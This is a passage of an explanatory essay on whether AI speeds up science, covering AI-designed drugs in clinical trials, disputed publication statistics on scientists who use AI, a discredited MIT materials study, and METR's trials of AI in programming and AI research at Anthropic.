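The high phase I success rate may not be due to AI either. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI projects have worked on well-understood biology, with types of molecule that are less likely to cause safety problems. Similar drugs discovered without AI might also do well in phase I.

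Newer data from IQVIA, a health data company, show a similar pattern. Its researchers checked that AI had played a part in each project, then compared small companies' AI projects with other projects at companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI projects succeeded in phase I, which Roland describes as a substantial advantage. In phase II, they succeeded about as often as the other projects, and too few had finished phase III to analyse.

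The IQVIA comparison is better than one with a historical average, but Bender's objection still applies. In the largest share of these projects, AI designed a molecule, usually for a target researchers already knew. A fairer test would compare AI projects with ordinary ones on equally familiar targets.

*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a second count by Haque and Sai-Palm, found 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials by December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Of these, 60 had completed phase I and only eight had completed phase II. That is fewer than the ten with results in the 2024 analysis, so the two teams must have used different definitions.

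### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose both the target and the molecule, which makes the drug a more demanding test of AI than most.

The company's researchers used software called PandaOmics to find a target. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* explains that they trained its models on biological data from patients and on text such as scientific papers and trial results. They then filtered its suggestions for proteins that a small, patentable molecule could act on. The top choice was TNIK, which cancer researchers had studied but which was new as a target for this disease.

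A second AI system generated molecules to fit TNIK's structure. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the molecules had to form a hydrogen bond with a particular amino acid and fill a deep pocket nearby with a water-repelling group. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that it took about 18 months to get from target discovery to a drug candidate. Human tests began about a year later, and a phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers found the drug safe enough to continue testing.

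In the phase IIa trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, doctors at 22 sites in China gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Their main aim was to check safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

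This is encouraging but weak evidence that the drug works. The 95% confidence interval was 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. Roughly combining the two gives a difference of 119 millilitres, with a plausible range from just below zero to about 250. Individual measurements were also noisy. In two patients, lung capacity differed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment.

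*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that the average gain exceeds the roughly 80 millilitres doctors consider meaningful to patients, but the lower end of the interval is far below that. IntuitionLabs adds that only 67% of the high-dose group completed treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. Across the trial, seven patients stopped treatment because of liver problems, although four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease.

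Insilico skipped the larger phase IIb trial that often comes next and went straight to phase III in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug. According to the Chinese financial news report *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (金融界, 2026), the company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and treat them for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over the year.

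Phase III began about two years after the last phase IIa patient finished in August 2024, a longer gap than the 18 months it took to find the target and design the drug. If each centre enrols patients as fast as in phase IIa, phase III enrolment will take about 19 months, and results could arrive in about spring 2029 at the earliest.

Bristol Myers Squibb tested admilparant, another drug for the same disease, in about 1,255 patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lower dose met the trial's main goal but the higher dose missed statistical significance. A large trial is therefore necessary, because the best result among three small dose groups, such as rentosertib's, is an uncertain guide to what a larger trial will find.

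Insilico calls its phase III trial the world's first for a drug driven by generative AI. IntuitionLabs reports that Generate:Biomedicines had already started a phase III trial of GB-0895, an asthma antibody engineered with AI, in December 2025. Insilico has a stronger claim to be first with a drug for which AI also chose the target.

### Zasocitinib and the definition of an AI drug

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. Takeda has tested it in phase III trials with nearly 3,000 people, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the company's application under priority review, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that a decision is expected in mid-March 2027.

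Whether zasocitinib would be the first approved AI drug depends on what counts as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from Schrödinger. Pharma Now lists this software among AI chemistry platforms, while IntuitionLabs describes it as physics-based, meaning that it calculates how molecules should behave from physical laws rather than learning this only from examples. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) concludes that the FDA had approved no drug discovered or designed by AI as of October 2026.

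Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. Bristol Myers Squibb's existing drug Sotyktu blocks the same enzyme, so AI did not have to find a new target. In June, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported the results of Takeda's direct comparison of the two drugs. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu.

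Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, attributes the gap to differences in how selectively the drugs block TYK2 and how long they suppress an inflammatory signal. She led the trial, so she is not neutral, but the comparison itself is strong evidence that a better molecule can help patients much more, even with the same target.

### What faster discovery and better odds would each change

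Suppose a company takes four years to find a candidate, one year to test its safety in the laboratory and 8.3 years to take it through clinical development, or 13.3 years in total. Halving the first step would save two years, so the drug would arrive 15% sooner. Cutting that step to 13 months, Insilico's average, would save nearly three years, or 22%.

The table compares this with better success rates. It starts with 1,000 drugs entering phase I. Of these, 50% pass phase I, 29% of those pass phase II, and about 54% of the drugs that pass phase II win approval. The costs use Santoro's averages and count one trial per phase, with $20 million for phase III. They leave out discovery and the cost of tying up money for years, so the differences between rows matter more than the amounts.

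| Change | Years to approval | Drugs approved | Trial costs per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 79 | $170 million |
| Discovery takes half as long | 11.3 | 79 | $170 million |
| Phase I success rises to 75% | 13.3 | 119 | $153 million |
| Phase II success rises to 40% | 13.3 | 109 | $133 million |
| Both success rates rise | 13.3 | 163 | $121 million |

Faster discovery gets each drug to patients earlier, but it doesn't make any drug more likely to work. If a company starts ten projects a year, the number entering trials will rise temporarily as the faster projects arrive, then return to its previous annual rate. The company will get more approvals only if its chemists use the saved time to start more projects and someone funds the extra trials. Hospitals and trial budgets are the bottleneck here, as the pilot plant was in the enzyme example.

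Higher phase I success leads to more approvals, but it also sends more drugs into phase II, where trials cost more and most drugs still fail. Raising phase II success to 40% produces slightly fewer approvals than raising phase I success to 75%, but it cuts trial costs per approval by about twice as much.

Santoro reports that Jayatunga and colleagues estimate AI could raise a drug's overall chance of reaching the market from 5–10% to 9–18%. They assume that AI-discovered drugs will do as well as others in phase III, which nobody has yet been able to check.

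### Whether AI can choose better targets

Phase I mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II also tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* uses this distinction to explain why AI-discovered drugs have done better than usual in phase I but not in phase II. PitchBook suggests that better targets may explain the phase I results, but the main benefit of a better target should appear in phase II.

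Santoro argues that AI has largely solved molecule design but has made little progress in choosing targets. Chemistry has firm rules and plenty of data, whereas researchers understand only fragments of how most diseases work. He accepts that better data and methods might change this.

Several failures fit his argument. BenevolentAI used AI to propose the target for BEN-2293, an eczema cream. In a trial of 91 adults, the cream was safe but missed its goals for reducing itch and inflammation. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). According to IntuitionLabs, a blood marker that the company expected to fall rose instead.

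In 2025, Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for abnormal blood vessels in the brain, after an apparent early benefit failed to last. Fortune (2025) reported that a mid-stage trial had found the drug safe, with little evidence that it worked. Lesions had shrunk in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. Rentosertib's 12-week result could fade in the same way.

Other AI drugs fail for reasons that provide little evidence about their targets. DSP-1181, the drug that took less than a year of early research, never got beyond phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies may also abandon drugs because of competition or a change of strategy.

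The case that AI finds better drug targets rests mostly on rentosertib. Insilico Medicine says the drug came from starting with the biology of ageing and disease rather than with a conventional target. Success in phase III would show that AI can find a good target that others had missed for this disease, but not how often it does so. Measuring that would require many phase II results, with separate success rates for targets chosen by AI and those already known.

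So far the evidence fits Santoro's view better, although zasocitinib suggests that he separates the molecule from the biology too sharply. Some drugs disappoint because the molecule acts on the right target too weakly or too briefly, and better design can fix that.

Predicted protein structures alone have had no clear effect on early drug research. Choosing drug targets is harder for AI to learn than predicting structures, because the training data is harder to get. AlphaFold2 could learn from structures that laboratories had already measured. To learn which targets lead to drugs that help patients, a model needs results from human trials, each of which costs millions of dollars and can take years.

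## Publication statistics on scientists who use AI, and a withdrawn study

Clinical trials can show whether one drug works, but not whether AI is speeding up science as a whole. Several teams have studied this using publication records, which cover millions of scientists over decades. These records rarely show who used AI, so researchers infer it from the text of papers, which can introduce selection effects.

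### Users publish three times as many papers

The largest of these studies appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where most papers about AI methods appear.

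To find papers that used AI, they trained a language model to recognise them from titles and abstracts. They took the first examples from well-known AI journals and conferences, then used the model to find other publications full of AI papers and trained it again on those. To test the model, experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three judging each. The model scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means it finds every AI paper and includes no others.

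It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Over the whole period, the most common methods included older statistical techniques for sorting and condensing data, along with neural networks for images. The study is therefore mostly about specialised AI, although it also covers the first years of chatbots. It misses any use that isn't mentioned in the title or abstract, such as help with writing.

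Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for the rest.

Prolific scientists have more chances to be counted as AI users, and that alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose 900 scientists have written 2 papers each and 100 have written 20 each, and a program labels 1% of all papers "AI" at random. About 18 scientists in each group will have at least one labelled paper. These 36 "users" average 11 papers each and the other scientists average 3.5, so the users look about three times as productive. This invented example doesn't show that selection explains the whole of the real gap, but it does show that a threefold gap is weak evidence that AI makes scientists more productive.

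The career results have a similar problem. Hao and colleagues found that junior scientists who used AI were less likely to leave research, but counted them as users if they had ever published an AI paper. People who stay in research longer have more time to publish one, so users would seem less likely to leave even if AI made no difference.

The team tried to account for selection by comparing users and non-users who had similar positions early in their careers. They also looked separately at scientists who had published continuously for several years. The gaps remained in both analyses, and the team concluded that AI itself contributes to them.

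These checks help with scientists who were ahead from the start, but not with those who pulled ahead later for another reason, such as joining a large laboratory that had plenty of data and also happened to use AI. They also don't stop a scientist who becomes prolific in mid-career from having more chances to be counted. Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

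### How the study measured topical ground

The other main finding is that AI papers cover 4.63% less topical ground than other papers. To measure this, the team used a program that converts each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. These act as coordinates, so papers on similar subjects end up close together. The team drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found their average position, and measured how far away the most distant paper was:

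topical ground = distance from the average position to the most distant paper in the batch

They did the same for 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. Equal batch sizes matter because a larger batch is more likely to include a very unusual paper. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six fields, and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Each measurement of a thousand papers depends on a single outlier, so it is easily skewed. But AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which accounts for how all the papers are spread out.

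It is less clear whether AI has narrowed science, as the paper's title suggests, because the study compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. Adding a cluster of AI papers to a field doesn't remove existing topics. The field becomes narrower only if scientists give up other subjects to work on ones suited to AI, and the 4.63% figure doesn't measure whether they do.

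Part of the gap may also come from the wording of abstracts. A paper that uses a neural network to find tumours shares a lot of vocabulary with one that uses a neural network to find cracks in rock, which could place them closer together than their subjects are. Papers that share any other popular method might look narrow for the same reason. Comparing AI papers with papers that all use electron microscopes, for example, would help test this.

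Hao and colleagues examined why AI papers cluster and found that the amount of available data mattered most. Funding priorities and a topic's earlier popularity had almost no relationship with the clustering. This is a plausible reason to worry that questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena began, will get less attention. But the pattern doesn't hold for every tool, since AlphaFold2 learned from an unusually rich archive and biologists then turned towards proteins that had no known structure.

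### A study that found more novelty

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared about 698,000 papers that used AI with a sample of about 430,000 that didn't, all published between 2004 and 2024, and measured novelty in two ways.

One measure is whether a paper cites combinations of journals that other papers rarely cite together. The other is whether it introduces a new phrase that at least one later paper reused. The table shows how much more likely AI papers were to be in the top tenth of their field for unusual combinations, or to introduce a new phrase. The figures are in percentage points and are adjusted for field, year, number of authors and similar differences.

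| Type of AI paper | Unusual combinations | New phrases |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.1 | +5.0 |
| Applies an existing AI model | +19.1 | +2.3 |
| Adapts an AI model to the problem | +12.0 | +10.2 |
| Develops new AI methods | +10.3 | +7.3 |

The first column is hard to interpret. A biologist who uses image recognition to count cells will cite both computer science and biology journals, an unusual mix even if the experiment is routine. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain much of the result for papers applying existing models.

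New phrases are better evidence of new ideas, but that result depends on the adjustments. Before adjustment, AI papers were slightly less likely to introduce a new phrase (20.6% compared with 22.4%). Scientists who adapted a model to their problem introduced new phrases much more often than those who applied an existing one, although better-resourced teams may also be more likely to adapt models.

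The two studies can both be right, because one measures how unusual each paper is and the other measures how spread out a group of papers is. Imagine 1,000 doctors who each publish a paper applying the same image-recognition program to scans of a different organ or disease. Each paper counts as novel because it cites an unusual mix of computing and medical journals. But all 1,000 papers are about recognising things in scans, so the group covers a narrow range of topics.

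### Scientists who write with language models

Neither study provides much evidence about chatbots, which many scientists now use to write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of chatbots in 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. The preprints came from three archives and dated from 2018 to June 2024.

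The team built a detector by asking GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to rewrite abstracts from before 2023. The detector compares the words in a new abstract with those in the human originals and the rewrites. The team dated each scientist's adoption of a language model to the month of their first flagged paper. It then used difference-in-differences to compare changes in output between adopters and similar non-adopters.

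After scientists adopted language models, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computing, by 52.9% on the biology archive bioRxiv, and by 59.8% on the social science archive SSRN. The largest increases, of up to 89%, were among scientists with Asian names working at Asian institutions. The team attributes this to language models saving the most time for people who write in a second language.

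Kusumegi and colleagues did not claim to have shown cause and effect. They warned that scientists who adopt these tools may differ from others. They also warned that the adoption date might depend on productivity, and this turned out to be a serious problem.

### How random flags produce the same rise

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption creates an apparent rise even if language models have no effect. If the detector flags each paper with probability *p*, and a scientist posts *n* papers in a month, then:

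chance of at least one flag that month = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance of a flag grows with *n*, so the first flag tends to come in a busy month. More importantly, the months just before it have no flags, which makes them quieter than usual on average. Later months can have flags or not, so output returns to normal and looks as if it has risen.

Suppose a scientist posts one paper in half of all months and three in the other half, for an average of two, and the detector flags 20% of papers at random. A month with one paper has an 80% chance of no flags, and a month with three has a 51% chance. One-paper months are therefore overrepresented before the first flag, which lowers the average for that period to 1.78 papers. Later months average 2. The scientist's output seems to have risen by 12%, although the underlying publishing rate has not changed.

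If papers arrive at random at a steady average rate, the false rise has a simple formula. On the logarithmic scale that both teams use, it is:

false rise = −log(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20%, this gives 0.22, or an increase of 25%. The rise is larger if papers come in bursts.

Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv part of the original study and replaced the detector with flags that could not reveal AI use.

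| What triggers the flag | Average rise, log scale | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| The AI detector, as in the original study | 0.36 | 43% |
| An ordinary word: "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 | 45% |
| Chance | 0.30 | 35% |
| The AI detector, in the years before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

The random flags produced an "effect" of 0.16 when they marked 10% of papers and 0.44 when they marked 30%, so its size depended on the share of papers flagged. In simulations where scientists' output never changed, the method still found a statistically significant rise 99.8% of the time. Assigning adoption dates at random reduced this to 4.9%, about the rate expected by chance.

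The version of *Scientific production in the era of large language models* published in August (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) added a test that reversed the detector, dating each scientist's "adoption" of AI from their first paper that did *not* look AI-written. Output rose after that paper too.

The same flaw could affect the comparison between groups. If the detector flags more papers by scientists who write in a second language, perhaps because they use chatbots more, the formula gives them a larger false rise. This method therefore can't show whether the extra gain for Asian scientists is real.

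### What survives of the original finding

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied that summer in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026). They accepted that the false rise exists but argued that it is too small to explain their whole result.

They first objected to the tests with meaningless flags. If language models raise output, adopters post more papers and are more likely to be flagged even at random. Adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the randomly flagged scientists as chance would predict, so the tests could have picked up part of a real effect.

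They also pointed out that a fair comparison needs random flags that are as frequent as the detector's. When they matched the rates, they still found a larger rise with the detector. They then tried four other methods designed to avoid the false rise. The table gives the results that can be expressed as a percentage. Where it gives two figures, the higher one comes from counting only papers that look more strongly AI-written.

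| Comparison | Difference in output | Same test before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Real flags and equally frequent random flags | 13% to 20% | Not given |
| Scientists flagged in 2023: early 2024 and early 2022 | 17% to 25% | −1% to 0% |
| Newly flagged scientists and equally productive ones not yet flagged | 7% | No clear difference |
| Flags on the most and the least AI-like papers | 15% | None, or negative |

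The fourth method, which used no adoption date, showed that scientists posted more papers in the three months after their writing looked more AI-assisted than usual. Again, this pattern did not appear before ChatGPT.

In their reply, Kusumegi and colleagues make a good case that scientists who write with language models post more papers than otherwise expected. Five results that point the same way are harder to dismiss than one, especially when most of the checks on earlier years found nothing. But the original 36% is no longer a credible estimate of the increase. The new estimates range from 7% to 25%, and the researchers now defend only the existence of a positive link, not its size.

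The comparison of 2024 with 2022 has no control group, so it would also reflect anything else that changed in those years. The earlier period used for the checks includes the pandemic, when submissions jumped and then fell back, so it may not represent a normal period. Kusumegi and colleagues call the 7% a lower bound because some scientists in the comparison group later adopt language models. It is a lower bound only on the link between AI use and output, and the effect of AI could be smaller.

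None of the new methods accounts for why scientists adopt a language model when they do. A scientist who has just finished three experiments has three papers to write, and so has a good reason to start using a chatbot, but she would have posted more papers than usual anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and still do not claim cause and effect.

Better evidence would come from knowing when scientists got access to a tool. Renault and colleagues suggest studying cases in which institutions introduce AI at different times or restrict it for reasons unrelated to how much their scientists publish.

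### Total submissions and the sudden rise in 2026

Counting every paper instead of tracking individual scientists also avoids the dating problem. Contaldi (2026) counted arXiv's monthly submissions. Computer science submissions grew quickly after 2022, but submissions outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year between January 2022 and November 2025, close to arXiv's usual rate.

This provides a check on the size of the earlier estimates. If scientists responsible for a quarter of those papers had increased their output by 36%, the total would have risen by about 9%. A 7% increase would have raised it by less than 2%, which would be easy to miss. The steady growth therefore fits a small effect better than a large one, although a large but gradual effect could be partly hidden in the trend.

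Submissions outside computer science then jumped, and from December 2025 to September 2026 they were 17% above their earlier trend. Mathematics submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. The increase began soon after companies released models that could work by themselves for long periods, writing and running code as well as producing text.

The pattern across fields supports a link with these models. Theoretical particle physicists submitted 21.6% more papers in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, compared with growth of 4.3% the year before. In experimental particle physics, which depends on data from huge machines, growth slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%. Single-author papers rose by about 70% in both mathematics and condensed matter physics, as one would expect if AI had taken over work that used to need a co-author.

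In mathematics, about two thirds of the growth came from a larger number of authors, so a few people submitting many papers don't account for most of it. But Contaldi cannot tell which papers used AI, and something else that affected theoretical fields in early 2026 could have produced the same pattern.

For his own paper, an AI model collected the data, did the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, with about 60 interactions from him. He estimates that the same work would normally have taken at least a week.

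### Why more papers may not mean more progress

Contaldi notes that submission counts can't show whether mathematicians are proving twice as many results. General-purpose models proved famous conjectures in 2026, so some of the new papers may be very valuable. Others may repeat known results, contain only part of a result that was split across several papers, or be wrong.

Language models also make weak papers harder to spot. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex the writing in each preprint was and whether a journal or conference later published it. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Complex writing is therefore no longer a good sign of careful work, though this doesn't mean that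 AI-assisted papers are worse on average. The dispute over adoption dates does not affect these findings, because they come from comparing papers rather than scientists' output over time.

Publishing more papers could even leave scientists knowing less. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI makes studies much faster, but the studies tend to share errors. Suppose each study of a drug has a random error of about 10 units, plus an error of 2 units from the AI tool they all use. Averaging 100 studies reduces the random error to about 1 unit, but the shared error stays at 2 however many studies there are.

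In the model, knowledge improves at first as AI does a larger share of the studies, because more studies cancel out more random error. Beyond some point it declines, because studies with shared errors displace independent ones. The decline is steeper if scientists using AI are more likely to leave negative results unpublished. The position of the peak depends on the numbers assumed, so the model shows only that a loss is possible.

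### The materials study that MIT disowned

An experiment that gave an AI tool to randomly chosen scientists and counted their discoveries would avoid many of these problems. In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed to have data from such an experiment.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large US company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, introducing it in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and new products rose by 17%. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output because they could tell which of the tool's suggestions were promising, while the bottom third gained little. The paper also reported that 82% of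 the scientists enjoyed their work less.

The paper seemed to answer almost every question economists had about AI and research, and it spread quickly. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it in the *Wall Street Journal*. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both cited it. Toner-Rodgers reported on his website that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal, had invited him to revise and resubmit it.

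In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the truth of the research. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) explains that the university had carried out a confidential review after receiving allegations about the paper. It told the journal of its concerns and asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, because the author had not requested this when MIT directed him to. Acemoglu and Autor, who had reported their own doubts to the university, said that nobody should rely on the findings. Toner-Rodgers is no longer at MIT. The university did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy laws.

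*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a materials scientist, lists warning signs that readers could have noticed earlier:

- Very few companies have over 1,000 scientists looking for new materials, and fewer still divide them fairly evenly between such different areas as metals and biological materials.
- It would be odd for a company to run such an expensive experiment and then hand the data to one new doctoral student instead of publishing it.
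- Nearly every result was clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a study of something as messy as research.
- The paper used one scale to compare how new the materials were, although novelty means something quite different for an alloy and a plastic.

The blogger admits seeing the press coverage but not reading the paper, because it seemed unsurprising that AI made researchers more productive. Economists were also poorly placed to judge the chemistry, and the materials scientists who could have were not the paper's main audience.

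Nobody has shown that the paper's data describe real scientists, so the 44% figure cannot be used even as a rough estimate or an upper limit. Nor is it evidence against AI, since a discredited study provides no evidence for either small or large effects. The paper's claims about which scientists gain most and how much they enjoy their work are also unsupported, as is any forecast that used its figures.

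A real experiment of this kind would still be very valuable. If a company chose at random which teams got a tool first, the early and late teams should be alike on average in talent, funding and ambition. A lasting difference in output would then be good evidence that access to the tool caused it. The researchers would need many teams, not just many scientists, because people in the same team share ideas and equipment.

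They would also need independent chemists to check a sample of the discoveries without knowing which teams had the tool. A count of new materials is misleading if it includes known ones, as A-Lab's critics found. Patents and products take longer to appear, and the comparison ends once every team has the tool, so the company would have to keep some teams waiting for a year or more.

Even then, the result would apply to one tool at one company. It would not show how much faster materials science would progress if every laboratory had the tool, because competing companies might find the same materials or have to wait for the same testing facilities.

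## Measured effects of general-purpose AI on software and AI research

Programming suits randomised experiments because researchers can decide at random when a programmer may use AI and record how long the work takes. AI companies use general-purpose AI for more research tasks than most other laboratories do, including writing code, setting up experiments and analysing results. Much of the best evidence on AI's effects in programming and AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

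### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment by METR with 16 experienced programmers who worked on major open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and reuse. They did real work on their own projects rather than artificial exercises. Each programmer chose tasks from a to-do list and split the large ones into pieces of an hour or two. METR then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each of the 246 tasks.

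This random choice avoids the selection effects that weaken publication statistics.

Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Yet the programmers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

METR (2025) described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. Experienced programmers working on code they know well may have less to gain than newcomers. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, admitted to holding back some tasks because they felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, and others because they were too large and open-ended for the trial. If AI would have helped most with those tasks, the trial made AI look less useful than it was.

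### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original programmers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
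| New programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

AI seems to have gone from slowing the returning programmers down to speeding them up, but both later results are also consistent with no effect. METR itself called the data unreliable, mainly because programmers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason.

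One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a programmer has one such task and nine others that take two hours with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer submits only the other nine tasks, the trial will show no saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it cannot tell by how much. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and programmers. It estimated a speedup of about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favoured large gains. The effect could plausibly be larger than the measured average, but no adjustment can recover the times of tasks that nobody submitted.

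Task times had also become harder to measure. Some programmers left an AI agent working on one task while they did another, so they could not say how long either had taken. Others wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI, or chose different kinds of task. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

METR has considered several new designs, each with drawbacks. Randomly assigning people to use AI for everything or nothing would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up. Setting the same tasks for everyone would also prevent people from holding tasks back, but the tasks would be less like the programmers' real work. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

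### What surveys and code counts add

Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but the first trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separate questions about how much faster people worked with AI and how much more value they produced. The two can differ a lot, because a programmer who finishes three times as many tasks may be using the extra time for small improvements that were not worth doing before.

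The same doubts apply to surveys inside AI companies. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence in a risk report and concluded that it showed little about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic for basic details of a later survey, such as the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

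Records of finished code measure output without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output in every economic model he tried. He presents this as his own view, and some colleagues disagree.

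The gain should be well below eightfold because coding is only part of the job and the extra code is probably less valuable on average. When code is easier to write, people also write code they need less, such as code for experiments they would previously have skipped. If AI also writes longer code for the same purpose, even the twofold gain is in doubt.

More code can also create work for others. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, the company Faros AI tracked 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual programmers were still producing more, but time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per programmer had grown several times faster than output. The comparison was not randomised, so AI may not have caused all of these changes, but they are what one would expect if faster coding had moved the bottleneck to review.

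### METR's estimate for Anthropic

How fast its models improve is ultimately what matters to an AI company. METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. Anthropic gave the team free use of its models but did not pay them.

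Anthropic also shared training records, figures on computing power and staff, and benchmark scores for models it had not released. The unreleased models matter because a company may use a model in its own research for months before releasing it. METR dated each model by when most employees could first use it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see from the released models alone.

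METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's main estimate was that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

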